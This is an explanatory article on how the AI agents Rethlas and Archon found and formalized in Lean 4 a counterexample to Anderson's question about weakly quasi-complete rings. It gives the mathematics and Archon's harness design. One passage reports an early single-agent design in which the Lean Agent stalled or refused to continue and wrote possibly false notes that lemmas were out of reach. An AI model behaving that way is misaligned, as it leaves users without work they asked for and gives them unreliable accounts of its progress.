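# Archon's Lean 4 formalization of the counterexample to Anderson's conjecture

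## Anderson's question, the two agents and what Lean checks

In April 2026 a team led by the Peking University mathematician Dong Bin reported that two AI agents had answered an open question in commutative algebra and produced a proof that a computer can check step by step. Daniel D. Anderson, a University of Iowa mathematician who died in 2022, had posed the question twelve years before the report. The team posted its preprint on April 4, according to the Spanish news site Vozpopuli, and revised it in May. It also released the checkable proof, which runs to 19,448 lines of Lean 4 code.

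Rethlas, the agent that found the answer, searches the mathematical literature, tries different approaches and writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls this process a "generate-verify loop". Archon, the agent that wrote the code, translates such a proof into Lean and supplies whatever the translation needs.

The answer to Anderson's question is no. Rethlas found a counterexample, a ring that has one of the two properties Anderson was comparing but lacks the other. Rethlas worked for about 45 minutes. Archon then spent about 80 hours formalizing the result, which means writing the definitions, statements and proofs in Lean so that a computer checks every step.

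The mathematical discovery took less than an hour and the formalization roughly a hundred times as long, but some press coverage did not distinguish between them. Peking University's *Chinese AI cracks decade-old maths problem without human input* (2026), a reprint of an article from *The Independent*, reports that the researchers solved "Anderson's algebra conjecture within 80 hours of runtime". TechRadar's *'Essentially no human intervention'* gives the same single figure. Neither article mentions a counterexample, so a reader of either would conclude that a machine spent more than three days confirming Anderson's conjecture. Vozpopuli reported a counterexample and attributed the 80 hours to the formalization alone.

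### Rings, ideals and closeness

A ring is a set of objects that you can add, subtract and multiply by the usual rules, but not always divide. Commutative algebra studies rings in which the order of multiplication does not matter, such as the integers or the polynomials in one or more variables. A unit is an element that has a multiplicative inverse in the ring. The only units in the integers are 1 and −1.

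An ideal is a non-empty subset of a ring that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each member. For example, the multiples of 6, written (6), form an ideal in the integers. Treating every element of an ideal $I$ as zero turns a ring $R$ into the quotient ring $R/I$, also called a homomorphic image of $R$. The quotient of the integers by (6) is the integers modulo 6.

In an integral domain, or domain for short, the product of two nonzero elements is never zero. An ideal is prime if its quotient is a domain. In the integers, (5) is prime but (6) is not, because 2 · 3 = 0 modulo 6. A unique factorization domain (UFD) is a domain in which every nonzero nonunit factors into primes in essentially one way. The integers are a UFD, but the numbers $a + b\sqrt{-5}$, with $a$ and $b$ integers, are not, since 6 factors as both 2 · 3 and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$.

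Anderson's question is about Noetherian local rings. A local ring has exactly one maximal ideal $M$, where maximal means that the only ideal strictly containing it is the whole ring. A ring is Noetherian if every ideal has a finite set of generators, or equivalently, if no chain of ideals can grow forever. Chains of ideals in a Noetherian ring can still shrink forever, and the question is about how they shrink.

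A simple example is the ring of all fractions with an odd denominator. Its maximal ideal $M$ consists of the fractions with an even numerator, because every other element has an inverse in the ring. In general, the power $M^k$ consists of all sums of products of $k$ elements of $M$. In this ring, it is the set of multiples of $2^k$.

These powers define a notion of closeness, in which two elements are close if their difference lies in $M^k$ for a large $k$. In the ring of fractions with odd denominators, the sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 4 and so on approach −1, since the sum of the first $n$ terms is $2^n - 1$, which differs from −1 by $2^n$. The sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 16, 1 + 2 + 16 + 512 and so on, in which the exponents of 2 are the square numbers, also get closer and closer to each other. But they have no limit in the ring, because the binary digits they build up never settle into a repeating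 pattern, as those of a fraction must. Adding all such missing limits to a local ring $R$ gives a larger ring, its completion $\widehat{R}$. A ring that already contains these limits is called complete.

### Quasi-complete and weakly quasi-complete

Claude Chevalley proved in 1943 that if a decreasing chain of ideals in a complete ring has only zero in common, then the ideals eventually lie inside any given power of the maximal ideal. Anderson's *Quasi-complete Semilocal Rings and Modules* (2014) starts from this theorem and studies rings and modules that satisfy conditions of this kind, whether or not they are complete.

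Let $R$ be a Noetherian local ring with maximal ideal $M$. It is *quasi-complete* if for every decreasing sequence of ideals $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \cdots$ and every integer $k \geq 1$ there is an index $s_k$ with

$$A_{s_k} \subseteq \Big(\bigcap_{n \geq 1} A_n\Big) + M^k .$$

It is *weakly quasi-complete* if this holds for every decreasing sequence with $\bigcap_{n} A_n = 0$, in which case the condition shortens to

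$$A_{s_k} \subseteq M^k .$$

In words, for every decreasing chain of ideals and every $k$, from some index on, every element of the ideals is the sum of an element of the chain's intersection and an element of $M^k$. The weak version requires this only for chains whose intersection is zero.

The fractions with odd denominators satisfy both conditions. They form a discrete valuation ring (DVR), a local domain that is not a field and in which every nonzero ideal is a power of $M$. The chain $M \supseteq M^2 \supseteq M^3 \supseteq \cdots$ has zero intersection, because no nonzero fraction is divisible by every power of 2, and the choice $s_k = k$ works. If another decreasing chain stops shrinking, its ideals eventually equal the intersection, so the condition holds. If it never stops, its ideals are powers of $M$ with exponents growing without bound, so for each $k$ one of them lies inside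 $M^k$. So the ring is quasi-complete, although it is not complete.

The conditions can also fail. Take the quotients $f/g$ of polynomials in $X$ and $Y$ with rational coefficients, where $g$ has a nonzero constant term. They form a Noetherian local ring whose maximal ideal $M$ consists of the elements with value zero at the origin. Let $A_n$ be the set of elements that, after one substitutes $e^X - 1$ for $Y$, become a power series in $X$ with no term below $X^n$. These sets are ideals, and they decrease. An element that belongs to all of them must vanish under the substitution, and only zero does so, since $e^X$ satisfies no polynomial equation with coefficients that are polynomials in $X$. The intersection is thus zero. Yet each $A_n$ contains the element

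$$Y - \Big(X + \frac{X^2}{2!} + \cdots + \frac{X^{n-1}}{(n-1)!}\Big),$$

which has a linear term and so lies outside $M^2$. No ideal in the chain ever fits inside $M^2$, and the ring is not even weakly quasi-complete.

Completeness implies quasi-completeness, which implies weak quasi-completeness. The DVR above shows that the first implication does not reverse. Anderson asked whether weak quasi-completeness implies quasi-completeness.

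### A question more than a conjecture

The question is Problem 8a in *Open problems in commutative ring theory* (Cahen, Fontana and colleagues, 2013), a list collected from specialists for a volume that Springer published in 2014. Problem 8a reads, in full: "Is a weakly quasi-complete ring quasi-complete?" The paper's acknowledgements credit Problem 8 to Anderson.

Cahen and colleagues add two facts that narrow the search for an answer. The first concerns domains of dimension one, where the dimension is the number of steps in the longest chain of prime ideals, each strictly inside the next. A one-dimensional Noetherian local domain is quasi-complete exactly when its completion is a domain (it is then called *analytically irreducible*), and the same condition characterizes weak quasi-completeness, so no such ring can have one property without the other.

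A ring is quasi-complete if and only if every homomorphic image of it is weakly quasi-complete. To see this, suppose a chain of ideals $A_n$ in $R$ has intersection $I$. The images of these ideals in $R/I$ have intersection zero, so the weak condition applies there. Pulling its conclusion back to $R$ gives $A_{s_k} \subseteq I + M^k$, which is the full condition. The converse holds by the same argument, since every chain in a quotient comes from a chain in $R$. Anderson's question is therefore equivalent to asking whether every quotient of a weakly quasi-complete ring is weakly quasi-complete. Rethlas's counterexample is a weakly quasi-complete UFD with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

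The press name "Anderson's conjecture" is loose, because Problem 8a doesn't indicate which answer Anderson expected. Anderson did publish a conjecture in the same 2014 volume, but it concerns Problem 8b, which asks whether the ring of polynomial quotients described above, with two or more variables and coefficients from any field, is quasi-complete or weakly quasi-complete. Anderson conjectured that it is not even weakly quasi-complete and proved this for countable fields. *Quasi-Completeness and Localizations of Polynomial Domains* (Farley, 2016), a three-page paper submitted in November 2014, proved it for every field. The published conjecture had therefore been a theorem for almost ten years when Rethlas took up Problem 8a.

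The label "Anderson's conjecture" appears in mathematical writing as well as in journalism. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *On Some Open Problems in Commutative Algebra Resolved by Rethlas*, a companion paper for mathematicians, as the heading for Problem 8a, which is to prove that there exists a weakly quasi-complete ring that is not quasi-complete. Someone who knows only the name cannot tell whether the result proved or refuted a conjecture. "Anderson's question" avoids this ambiguity, and Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that Anderson asked whether the two properties coincide.

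### What Lean checks

Experts usually check a proof by reading it, and Jiang and colleagues thank Shiji Lyu for doing this with Rethlas's proof. A computer can check a formal proof. Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof checker. It treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a program of that type. Lean can therefore check a proof much as a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a word.

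People and AI agents rarely write such programs out in full. They mostly write tactics, which are short commands that tell Lean to do things like simplify an expression or argue by induction, and Lean expands these into a complete proof. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks every step of that proof against the rules of Lean's logic. Because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of what produced it, a faulty tactic cannot turn a false statement into a theorem unless the kernel is faulty too.

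Most projects also build on Mathlib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions and proved theorems that Lean's users maintain. Mathlib already defines rings, ideals, local rings and the Noetherian condition, so Archon had to add only the definitions of the two completeness properties to state the answer to Anderson's question.

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. The following one says that the order of addition does not matter for natural numbers:

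```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) :
    a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet. Lean compiles the file all the same and prints a warning, which lets an author lay out a large project as a series of statements and prove them in any order. Each `sorry` marks a proof obligation, a statement that still needs its proof. The public leaderboard for AI formalization on Lean's website displays its problems in this form, with a flag that the declaration uses `sorry`. Replacing the placeholder completes the theorem:

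```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) :
    a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The last line now cites a theorem from Lean's own library, and the kernel confirms that this theorem proves the statement in the first two lines.

Anyone can also obtain a theorem without proving it by declaring a new axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A careless axiom could contradict the rest of the logic and make every statement provable, so Lean can list all the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard ones: logically equivalent statements are equal, related elements become equal in a quotient, and one can choose an element from any non-empty type. The last is a form of the axiom of choice, and the construction of Rethlas's counterexample relies on it heavily.

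A person can trust a proof without reading it if the Lean project compiles, contains no `sorry` and uses only the standard axioms. Romero (2026) describes an extreme case in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, working with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, and his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Nobody will read the whole proof, so confidence in the theorem rests on independent checks of the code.

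A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, because the kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what mathematicians intend. Suppose Archon had defined quasi-completeness without the intersection, and so required $A_{s_k} \subseteq M^k$ of every decreasing chain. The ring of fractions with odd denominators would then fail the definition, since the constant chain $M, M, M, \ldots$ never enters $M^2$, but it is weakly quasi-complete. A short Lean file could therefore prove that some weakly quasi-complete ring is not "quasi-complete", and the kernel would be right to accept the proof, even though it would have no bearing on Anderson's question.

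## The informal proof that Archon received

Archon started from a Markdown file of a few pages, in which Rethlas had written three lemmas and a theorem. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the file with only its formatting changed. Jiang and colleagues give the same argument in four steps.

A counterexample needs only a weakly quasi-complete ring $A$ with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete, since every quotient of a quasi-complete ring is weakly quasi-complete. Rethlas first chose a complete ring $T$ that is easy to calculate with, then used a theorem from the literature to get a suitable ring $A$ with completion $T$.

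### Two tests on the completion

Let $R$ be a Noetherian local domain with maximal ideal $M$, and let $\widehat{M}$ be the maximal ideal of its completion $\widehat{R}$. Since $R$ is a subring of $\widehat{R}$, the intersection $P \cap R$ is a prime ideal of $R$ for every prime ideal $P$ of $\widehat{R}$. The *generic formal fiber* of $R$ is the set of prime ideals $P$ of $\widehat{R}$ with $P \cap R = 0$. It is trivial when the zero ideal is its only member.

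Weak quasi-completeness is the same thing as a trivial generic formal fiber:

$$R \text{ is weakly quasi-complete} \iff P \cap R \neq 0 \text{ for every nonzero prime } P \text{ of } \widehat{R}.$$

Ju and colleagues call this Farley's criterion, because Rethlas took it from Farley, who credits it to Anderson.

To see why a nontrivial fiber rules out weak quasi-completeness, suppose that $P$ is a nonzero prime with $P \cap R = 0$, and let $I_n = (P + \widehat{M}^n) \cap R$. These ideals decrease, and their intersection is $P \cap R = 0$. Pick a nonzero $x$ in $P$ and a $k$ such that $x$ lies outside $\widehat{M}^k$. For every $n \geq k$, some $r_n$ in $R$ differs from $x$ by an element of $\widehat{M}^n$. This $r_n$ lies in $I_n$ but not in $M^k$, so no $I_n$ is contained in $M^k$. The ring of polynomial quotients $f/g$ described earlier fails to be weakly quasi-complete for this reason.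 In that example, $P$ consists of the multiples of $Y - (e^X - 1)$ in the power series ring, and the $I_n$ are the ideals used there.

For the converse, suppose that some chain of ideals $I_n$ in $R$ has intersection zero, but no $I_n$ is contained in $M^k$. A limiting argument then gives a nonzero element $c$ of $\widehat{R}$ that lies in $I_n\widehat{R}$ for every $n$, and no nonzero multiple of $c$ lies in $R$. Some ideal of $\widehat{R}$ is maximal among those that contain $c$ and meet $R$ only in zero. This ideal is prime because $R$ is a domain, so it is a nonzero member of the generic formal fiber.

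Rethlas also needed a test for a bad quotient. For one-dimensional domains, the test is whether the ring is analytically irreducible, that is, whether its completion is a domain. Anderson derives this test from the criterion above. If $\widehat{R}$ is not a domain, it has a nonzero minimal prime $P$, and every element of $P$ is a zero divisor. A nonzero element of $R$ is never a zero divisor in $\widehat{R}$, so $P \cap R = 0$ and $R$ is not weakly quasi-complete.

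### The ring T and the ideal Q

Rethlas chose

$$T = \mathbb{C}[[x,y,z]]/(x^2 - yz), \qquad Q = (x,y)T .$$

The elements of $T$ are power series in $x$, $y$ and $z$ with complex coefficients, where $x^2$ and $yz$ are treated as equal. The equation $x^2 = yz$ defines a cone, and $T$ describes that cone near its tip.

The substitution $x = uv$, $y = u^2$, $z = v^2$ satisfies the relation $x^2 = yz$ and identifies $T$ with the power series in $u$ and $v$ that have only terms of even total degree. These series form a subring of the domain $\mathbb{C}u,v$, so $T$ is a domain. It is not a UFD, because $x \cdot x$ and $y \cdot z$ are different factorizations of the same element.

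Setting $x$ and $y$ to zero turns $T$ into $\mathbb{C}z$, which is a domain, so $Q$ is prime. The *height* of a prime ideal is the number of steps in the longest chain of primes that ends at it. Since $T$ has dimension two and $Q$ is strictly smaller than the maximal ideal $(x,y,z)$, no prime lies strictly between zero and $Q$, so $Q$ has height one.

The ideal $Q$ is not principal, meaning that it does not consist of the multiples of a single element. Suppose it consisted of the multiples of some $g$. Every element of $T$ is a constant plus terms of degree two or more in $u$ and $v$, and $g$ has no constant term, so the degree-two part of any multiple of $g$ is a constant times the degree-two part of $g$. But $Q$ contains both $u^2$ and $uv$, which are not constant multiples of the same quadratic form.

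Rethlas used a slightly different argument. It noted that $x$ and $y$ lie outside $M^2$, where $M$ is now the maximal ideal of $T$, and concluded that $Q$ needs two generators. The conclusion requires a stronger fact, that $\alpha x + \beta y$ lies in $M^2$ only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero. This holds because the relation $x^2 = yz$ has no linear terms.

Every height-one prime in a UFD is principal, so a UFD has no ideal like $Q$. The counterexample relies on $A$ being a UFD while its completion $T$ is not.

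### Jensen's corollary

Jensen (2006), in *Completions of UFDs with Semi-Local Formal Fibers*, determined when a complete ring is the completion of a UFD whose generic formal fiber has a prescribed largest member. His statement uses four more terms:

- The *depth* of a local ring is the length of the longest sequence in its maximal ideal such that each element is a non-zero-divisor modulo the earlier ones.
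- An *associated prime* of $T$ is a prime ideal that consists of all elements $t$ with $ts = 0$ for some fixed $s$.
- The *prime subring* of $T$ is the smallest subring, whose elements are the sums of copies of 1 and −1.
- The *localization* $T_J$ at a prime $J$ is the ring of fractions with numerators in $T$ and denominators in $T$ but outside $J$.

Let $T$ be a complete local ring with maximal ideal $M$ such that $T/M$ has as many elements as $T$, and let $P$ be a prime ideal of $T$. Jensen's Corollary 2.4 concerns local UFDs $A$ with completion $T$ for which the primes of $T$ that meet $A$ only in zero are exactly the primes inside $P$. Such an $A$ exists if and only if either $T$ is a field or a DVR and $P = (0)$, or $T$ has depth at least two and

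1. $P$ is not maximal and contains every associated prime of $T$,
2. $P$ contains no nonzero element of the prime subring, and
3. $P$ contains every prime $J$ that has height greater than one although $T_J$ has depth one.

Rethlas applied this with $P = (0)$, which makes the generic formal fiber trivial. $T$ is complete because it is a quotient of a power series ring. $T/M$ is $\mathbb{C}$, and $T$ has no more elements than $\mathbb{C}$, since countably many complex coefficients determine a power series. The depth of $T$ is two because $y$ is not a zero divisor in $T$ and $z$ is not a zero divisor in $T/yT = \mathbb{C}x,z/(x^2)$.

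The remaining conditions are easy to check for this ring. Since $T$ is a domain, its only associated prime is the zero ideal, which is not maximal here and contains no nonzero element of any subring. There are no primes $J$ of the kind described in the last condition, because $T$ is Cohen–Macaulay, meaning that its depth equals its dimension. This equality passes to every $T_J$, whose dimension is the height of $J$. Jensen remarks that the last condition is by far the hardest to check in general, but holds automatically in a class of rings that includes the Cohen–Macaulay ones.

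The corollary therefore gives a two-dimensional local UFD $A$ with completion $T$ and trivial generic formal fiber. By Farley's criterion, $A$ is weakly quasi-complete.

### The quotient that fails

Since $Q$ is a nonzero prime of $T$, it meets $A$ in a nonzero prime ideal $Q \cap A$. By a general fact about completions, $Q \cap A$ has height no greater than $Q$, so its height is one. Because $A$ is a UFD, $Q \cap A = aA$ for some prime element $a$ of $A$.

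The ideal $aT$, which consists of the multiples of $a$ in the larger ring, lies strictly inside $Q$ because $Q$ is not principal. If $aT$ were prime, the chain $0 \subset aT \subset Q$ would give $Q$ height at least two, but $Q$ has height one. So $aT$ is not prime, and $T/aT$ is not a domain. For example, if $a = y$, then $x$ is nonzero in $T/aT$ but its square $yz$ is zero.

The ring $T/aT$ is the completion of $A/aA$, so $A/aA$ is a one-dimensional domain whose completion is not a domain. By Anderson's criterion, $A/aA$ is not weakly quasi-complete, so $A$ is not quasi-complete.

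Rethlas could have ended the proof sooner by using another of Anderson's results, that a local ring $R$ is quasi-complete exactly when every ideal of $\widehat{R}$ has the form $J\widehat{R}$ for some ideal $J$ of $R$. If $A$ were quasi-complete, then $Q = (Q \cap A)T = aT$ would be principal, a contradiction. This argument uses neither the dimension of $A/aA$ nor its completion. Rethlas's own argument doesn't need the dimension either, because Anderson shows that a weakly quasi-complete local domain of any dimension is analytically irreducible. Archon nevertheless followed the file, and its code includes a proof that $A/aA$ has dimension one.

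### What the file leaves to the formalizer

A mathematician can accept a published theorem from a citation alone, but a Lean formalization must prove every cited result that Mathlib doesn't already contain. The table lists what Rethlas cited or skipped.

| Ingredient | Where it comes from | What Rethlas wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-complete exactly when all quotients are weakly quasi-complete | Anderson, via the problem statement | Quotation, no proof |
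| One-dimensional domains: weakly quasi-complete exactly when analytically irreducible | Anderson, via the problem statement | Quotation, no proof |
| Weakly quasi-complete exactly when the generic formal fiber is trivial | Farley | Quotation, no proof |
| Existence of $A$ | Jensen | Quotation and a check of the hypotheses |
| $T$ is Cohen–Macaulay; height of $Q \cap A$; completion of $A/aA$ | Standard theory | One-line reasons, no references |
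| $T$ is the ring of even power series in $u$ and $v$ | Rethlas | The substitution, but no proof that it is injective |
| $T$ has as many elements as $\mathbb{C}$ | Rethlas | An assertion |
| $Q$ needs two generators | Rethlas | An argument with a small gap |

These entries differ greatly in size. Jensen's corollary is a single lemma in the file, but about 15,000 of the 19,448 lines of code prove what Rethlas used from it.

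One reason is that Jensen does not spell out the construction of $A$. He proves one new lemma, refers the reader to four lemmas in a 1997 paper by Susan Loepp, and writes that "it is unnecessary to repeat the proof here". Loepp's paper builds on Heitmann's *Characterization of completions of unique factorization domains* (1993), which determines which complete local rings are completions of UFDs but does not prescribe the generic formal fiber. A formalizer has to combine the three papers into a single argument that constructs $A$ from a transfinite sequence of subrings of $T$.

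Loepp's own theorem would not have been enough. As Jensen quotes it, it covers complete domains like $T$ but allows only nonzero primes to be prescribed as the largest members of the fiber, and Rethlas needed the zero ideal. Rethlas used Jensen's corollary instead, but only the "if" half, and only for one ring and one prime, so Archon never had to prove that Jensen's conditions are necessary.

Rethlas cites the one-dimensional criterion as Anderson's "Corollary 2.2", the number used in the problem list by Cahen and colleagues, but in Anderson's published chapter it is part 3 of Corollary 2.

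### How Rethlas found Jensen's corollary

Rethlas found the corollary with the help of Matlas, the team's search engine for theorems, which then held about 13.6 million statements from arXiv papers and returned those closest in meaning to a query. According to Ju and colleagues, Rethlas first found the literature on the problem and reduced the question to finding a bad quotient. It then searched for a weakly quasi-complete ring with the quotient $k[X,Y]_{(X,Y)}$, the ring of polynomial quotients that Farley had shown not to be weakly quasi-complete, and found a 2019 paper by Sarah Fleming and colleagues on how a local ring relates to its completion. Rethlas then drew up three plans. Plan A was to enlarge a ring already known to fail into a weakly quasi-complete one, Plan B to control the generic formal fiber of a domain and then divide by an ideal that is not prime, and Plan C to glue a failing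 ring to a weakly quasi-complete one. Plans A and C failed, but while trying them Rethlas kept reading about completions and came across Jensen's paper, which suggested the ring $T$ and a clearer version of Plan B. That version became Plan D, the proof above, which Rethlas's internal verifier accepted.

It is less clear how much of the answer was in the prompt. Ju and colleagues write that they asked Rethlas to explore both possible answers. But the theorem in the file ends with an instruction to prove that some weakly quasi-complete ring is not quasi-complete, and according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a Rethlas file ends with the main theorem in its original wording. The run that produced this proof was therefore probably a search for a counterexample from the start. Rethlas would still have had to find the ring, but would not have had to try proving that no such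 ring exists.

### A more explicit counterexample

Anderson's question can also be answered without Jensen's corollary. Ju and colleagues gave the problem to the web version of GPT-5.4 Pro, which is from the same generation as the GPT-5.4 that powered Rethlas, and it produced a different valid counterexample. Masayoshi Nagata had described this ring in his 1962 book *Local Rings*, half a century before Anderson's question appeared, as a step towards another pathological example. The ring that Rethlas obtained is new, as far as Ju and colleagues know.

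Fix a prime number $p$ and let $k = \mathbb{F}_p(u_1, u_2, u_3, \ldots)$ be the field of rational functions in infinitely many variables over the field with $p$ elements. In this field $(s+t)^p = s^p + t^p$, so the $p$-th powers form a subfield $k^p$. Nagata's ring is

$$A = k^p[[X,Y]][k] = \bigcup_{n \geq 1} L_n[[X,Y]], \qquad L_n = k^p(u_1, \ldots, u_n).$$

The ring consists of the power series in $X$ and $Y$ whose coefficients all lie in a single field $L_n$. Its completion is the full power series ring $k[\![X,Y]\!]$.

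To show that $A$ is weakly quasi-complete, let $P$ be a nonzero prime of $kX,Y$ and $f$ a nonzero element of $P$. All coefficients of $f^p$ are $p$-th powers, so $f^p$ lies in $A$ as well as in $P$. Hence $P \cap A \neq 0$, and Farley's criterion applies.

For the bad quotient, let

$$\varphi = u_1X + u_2X^2 + u_3X^3 + \cdots, \qquad w = Y - \varphi, \qquad a = w^p = Y^p - \varphi^p .$$

The series $w$ is not in $A$, because its coefficients involve infinitely many of the $u_i$, but its $p$-th power $a = w^p$ is. The completion of $A/aA$ is $kX,Y/(w^p)$, where the multiples of $w$ form a nonzero prime ideal. If this ideal intersects $A/aA$ only in zero, then $A/aA$ is not weakly quasi-complete.

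It remains to show that every element $F$ of $A$ that is a multiple of $w$ in $kX,Y$ is also a multiple of $a$ in $A$. Such an $F$ lies in some $L_nX,Y$. Dividing it by $Y^p - \varphi^p$ leaves a remainder $b_0 + b_1Y + \cdots + b_{p-1}Y^{p-1}$, where the $b_i$ are power series in $X$ over $L_n$. Substituting $\varphi$ for $Y$ makes both $F$ and the divisor zero, so $b_0 + b_1\varphi + \cdots + b_{p-1}\varphi^{p-1} = 0$. But $\varphi$ satisfies no equation of degree less than $p$ over the Laurent series field $L_n((X))$, because $\varphi$ is not in that field but $\varphi^p$ is. So all the $b_i$ are zero, and $F$ is a multiple of $a$.

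Both proofs depend on a prime element of $A$ that stops being prime in the completion. That element is explicit in Nagata's ring, but Jensen's corollary only guarantees that it exists.

Formalizing the two proofs in Lean would require quite different work. Rethlas's proof starts from a concrete ring $T$, but it builds $A$ by a transfinite construction, and every stage has to preserve the required properties. Nagata's ring can be defined in one line, and the main task is to prove that it is Noetherian, a fact that GPT-5.4 Pro cites from Nagata's book.

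A direct proof that $A$ is Noetherian uses Cohen's theorem that a ring is Noetherian if all its prime ideals are finitely generated. The maximal ideal of $A$ is generated by $X$ and $Y$. Any other nonzero prime meets each $L_nX,Y$ in a nonzero, non-maximal prime, which is generated by a single element $f_n$ because $L_nX,Y$ is a two-dimensional UFD. Each $f_n$ is a multiple of $f_{n+1}$, so the lowest degree that occurs in $f_n$ never increases with $n$. Once this degree stops falling, $f_n$ and $f_{n+1}$ differ only by a unit, so $f_n$ generates the whole prime. Formalizing this proof would require division with remainder for power series and unique factorization in two variables, but no ordinals and hardly any cardinal arithmetic.

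Both proofs also need the definitions, the quotient criterion and Farley's criterion. These shared pieces are among the roughly 4,400 lines of Archon's code that are not devoted to Jensen's construction. On that basis, a rough estimate is that formalizing Nagata's counterexample might take 4,000 to 8,000 lines in total, less than half of what Archon wrote. The true figure would depend heavily on what Mathlib already contains for power series in several variables.

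## How Archon organizes a formalization

Archon is a harness, software that determines what a language model reads, which tools it can call and what it works on next. According to the README of frenzymath's *Archon*, the team's public code repository, the system is built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the model Claude Opus 4.6. Ju and colleagues tried to leave as much of the workflow as possible to the model, but they fixed the order of work. Archon first collects the sources, then lays out the project, proves its parts, and finally checks and tidies the result.

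### From papers to a compiled project

**Preparation.** Rethlas's file cites several theorems without proving them, so Archon also needed the papers that prove them. It used six, by Anderson, Farley, Jensen, Heitmann, Loepp and Chevalley. A person downloaded the paywalled PDFs and put them in the project's reference folder. Archon then ran text recognition on them and sorted the contents into structured Markdown files with names like `jensen_2006.md`, which an agent can search to open only the lemma it needs. The README advises users to supply even rough or partial sources, because they help the agents interpret notation and recognize results that Mathlib already has.

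**Scaffolding.** The Lean Agent, which the README calls a prover agent, reads the informal proof and lays out the project. It splits the argument into files by topic, writes a signature for each theorem (its name, hypotheses and conclusion) and puts a `sorry` where each proof should go. For example, Rethlas's proof uses the fact that every height-one prime ideal of a UFD is principal. A scaffold for this fact could look like this:

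```lean
theorem height_one_principal
    (R : Type) [CommRing R] [IsDomain R]
    [UniqueFactorizationMonoid R]
    (P : Ideal R) [P.IsPrime]
    (h : P.height = 1) :
    P.IsPrincipal := by
  sorry
```

The main choice at this stage is how finely to divide the argument, and Archon can change the division later. Mistakes in a theorem's signature are more serious. The theorem may be false if a hypothesis is missing. With an extra hypothesis, the proof may still go through, but the theorem may not apply where another file needs it.

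**Proving.** The Lean Agent tries to replace a `sorry` with a proof. It can cite a Mathlib theorem, build the missing theory itself or request outside mathematical help. If it gets stuck, it returns its diagnostics to the Plan Agent, which reconsiders the strategy and sends back a revised task.

Several Lean Agents can work at once when obligations do not depend on each other. Version 0.1.0 of frenzymath's *Archon* assigns one agent to each file and by default runs up to eight in parallel. According to its README, the first few runs typically take several hours because the agents clear all the easy obligations. Rounds become much shorter once only the hard ones remain.

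**Verification and polish.** Archon confirms that the whole project compiles and contains no `sorry`, added axiom or other means of bypassing a proof. It then shortens proofs and extracts lemmas that could be useful elsewhere.

### Why planning and proving are separate

A model's context is the text it works from when producing its next output, including instructions, files, tool results and its own earlier attempts. In an early design, one agent did all the work. Ju and colleagues noticed that its performance declined in long sessions, especially on difficult lemmas. The context filled up with failed attempts and pessimistic notes, and the agent became less likely to keep trying. If the agent wrote that a lemma was out of reach, that remark stayed in its context at every later step, even if it was false.

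Archon splits the work between two agents. The Plan Agent starts with a fresh context, breaks the work into tasks and gives specific guidance. The Lean Agent writes code for one limited task. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* states the general principle that a harness should give the model "everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading".

The observation about failures is a correlation. An agent is likely to fail many times on a hard lemma and also to give up on it, so the long record of failures need not be what makes it give up. The results after the split are better evidence. Ju and colleagues report that the Plan Agent largely eliminated the cases in which the Lean Agent stalled or refused to continue, though they do not give a count of stalls before and after.

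Better models may make parts of Archon unnecessary. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* argues that stronger models tend to stop needing components that compensate for a weakness, such as detailed instructions, but that the value of separate roles and limited contexts does not obviously depend on the model's strength. The argument is about agents that write proofs in ordinary language, but it should apply to Archon too, because eighty hours of attempts, compiler messages and notes is far more text than a model can process at once.

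### What the team added for Anderson's question

The team first tested the two-agent design on two problems from FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions were not public at the time. Harder problems and larger projects exposed two more faults. Agents sometimes lost track of what they had tried and repeated failed approaches. They also had trouble finding what they needed as the reference material grew.

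To stop the repetition, the team shortened each round of planning and proving and had every agent write a summary of its session. Shared status files record the current phase, the state of each file and the work done on individual obligations. In the released code, `PROJECT_STATUS.md` gives the number of remaining `sorry` placeholders, the solved and blocked theorems, and proof patterns worth reusing. Each session summary lists what the agents tried, what worked, what failed and why. An agent starting a new session can learn from these records without loading the full transcripts of earlier ones.

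The Review Agent runs between sessions and looks for trends across the most recent ones, so that the Plan Agent can change course if the project has stalled. The team added it because individual session summaries do not always show a stall. For example, three sessions in a row might each prove two helper lemmas for the same theorem without bringing it any closer to a proof, yet each summary on its own would look like progress. The Review Agent does not edit the formalization. Version 0.1.0 has a setting that skips the review to save time and money, and the Plan Agent still works without it.

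To address the reference problem, the team gave the project a clear folder structure, and agents load only the material for their current task. Published papers are kept separate from proof routes that Archon gets by asking another model, which makes it harder to mistake a suggestion for an established result.

The team also adapted the instructions to the project by telling the Plan Agent to follow the steps in the references whenever it judged them trustworthy. According to Ju and colleagues, this significantly reduced the time spent on unpromising alternatives.

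People can also give guidance during a run. The Plan Agent reads `USER_HINTS.md` once, acts on it and clears it, so this file suits instructions like "stop trying approach Y". A comment in a Lean file stays for whichever agent works on that file. Permanent changes go into the agents' prompts or into *skills*, which are instruction files for recurring situations.

### Searching Mathlib and reading the compiler

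Before proving a lemma, an agent should check whether Mathlib already contains it. This is hard because Mathlib has more than 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions, and a result may have an unfamiliar name or appear only as a special case of a more general one. For instance, a text search for "UFD" could miss theorems stated for a `UniqueFactorizationMonoid`.

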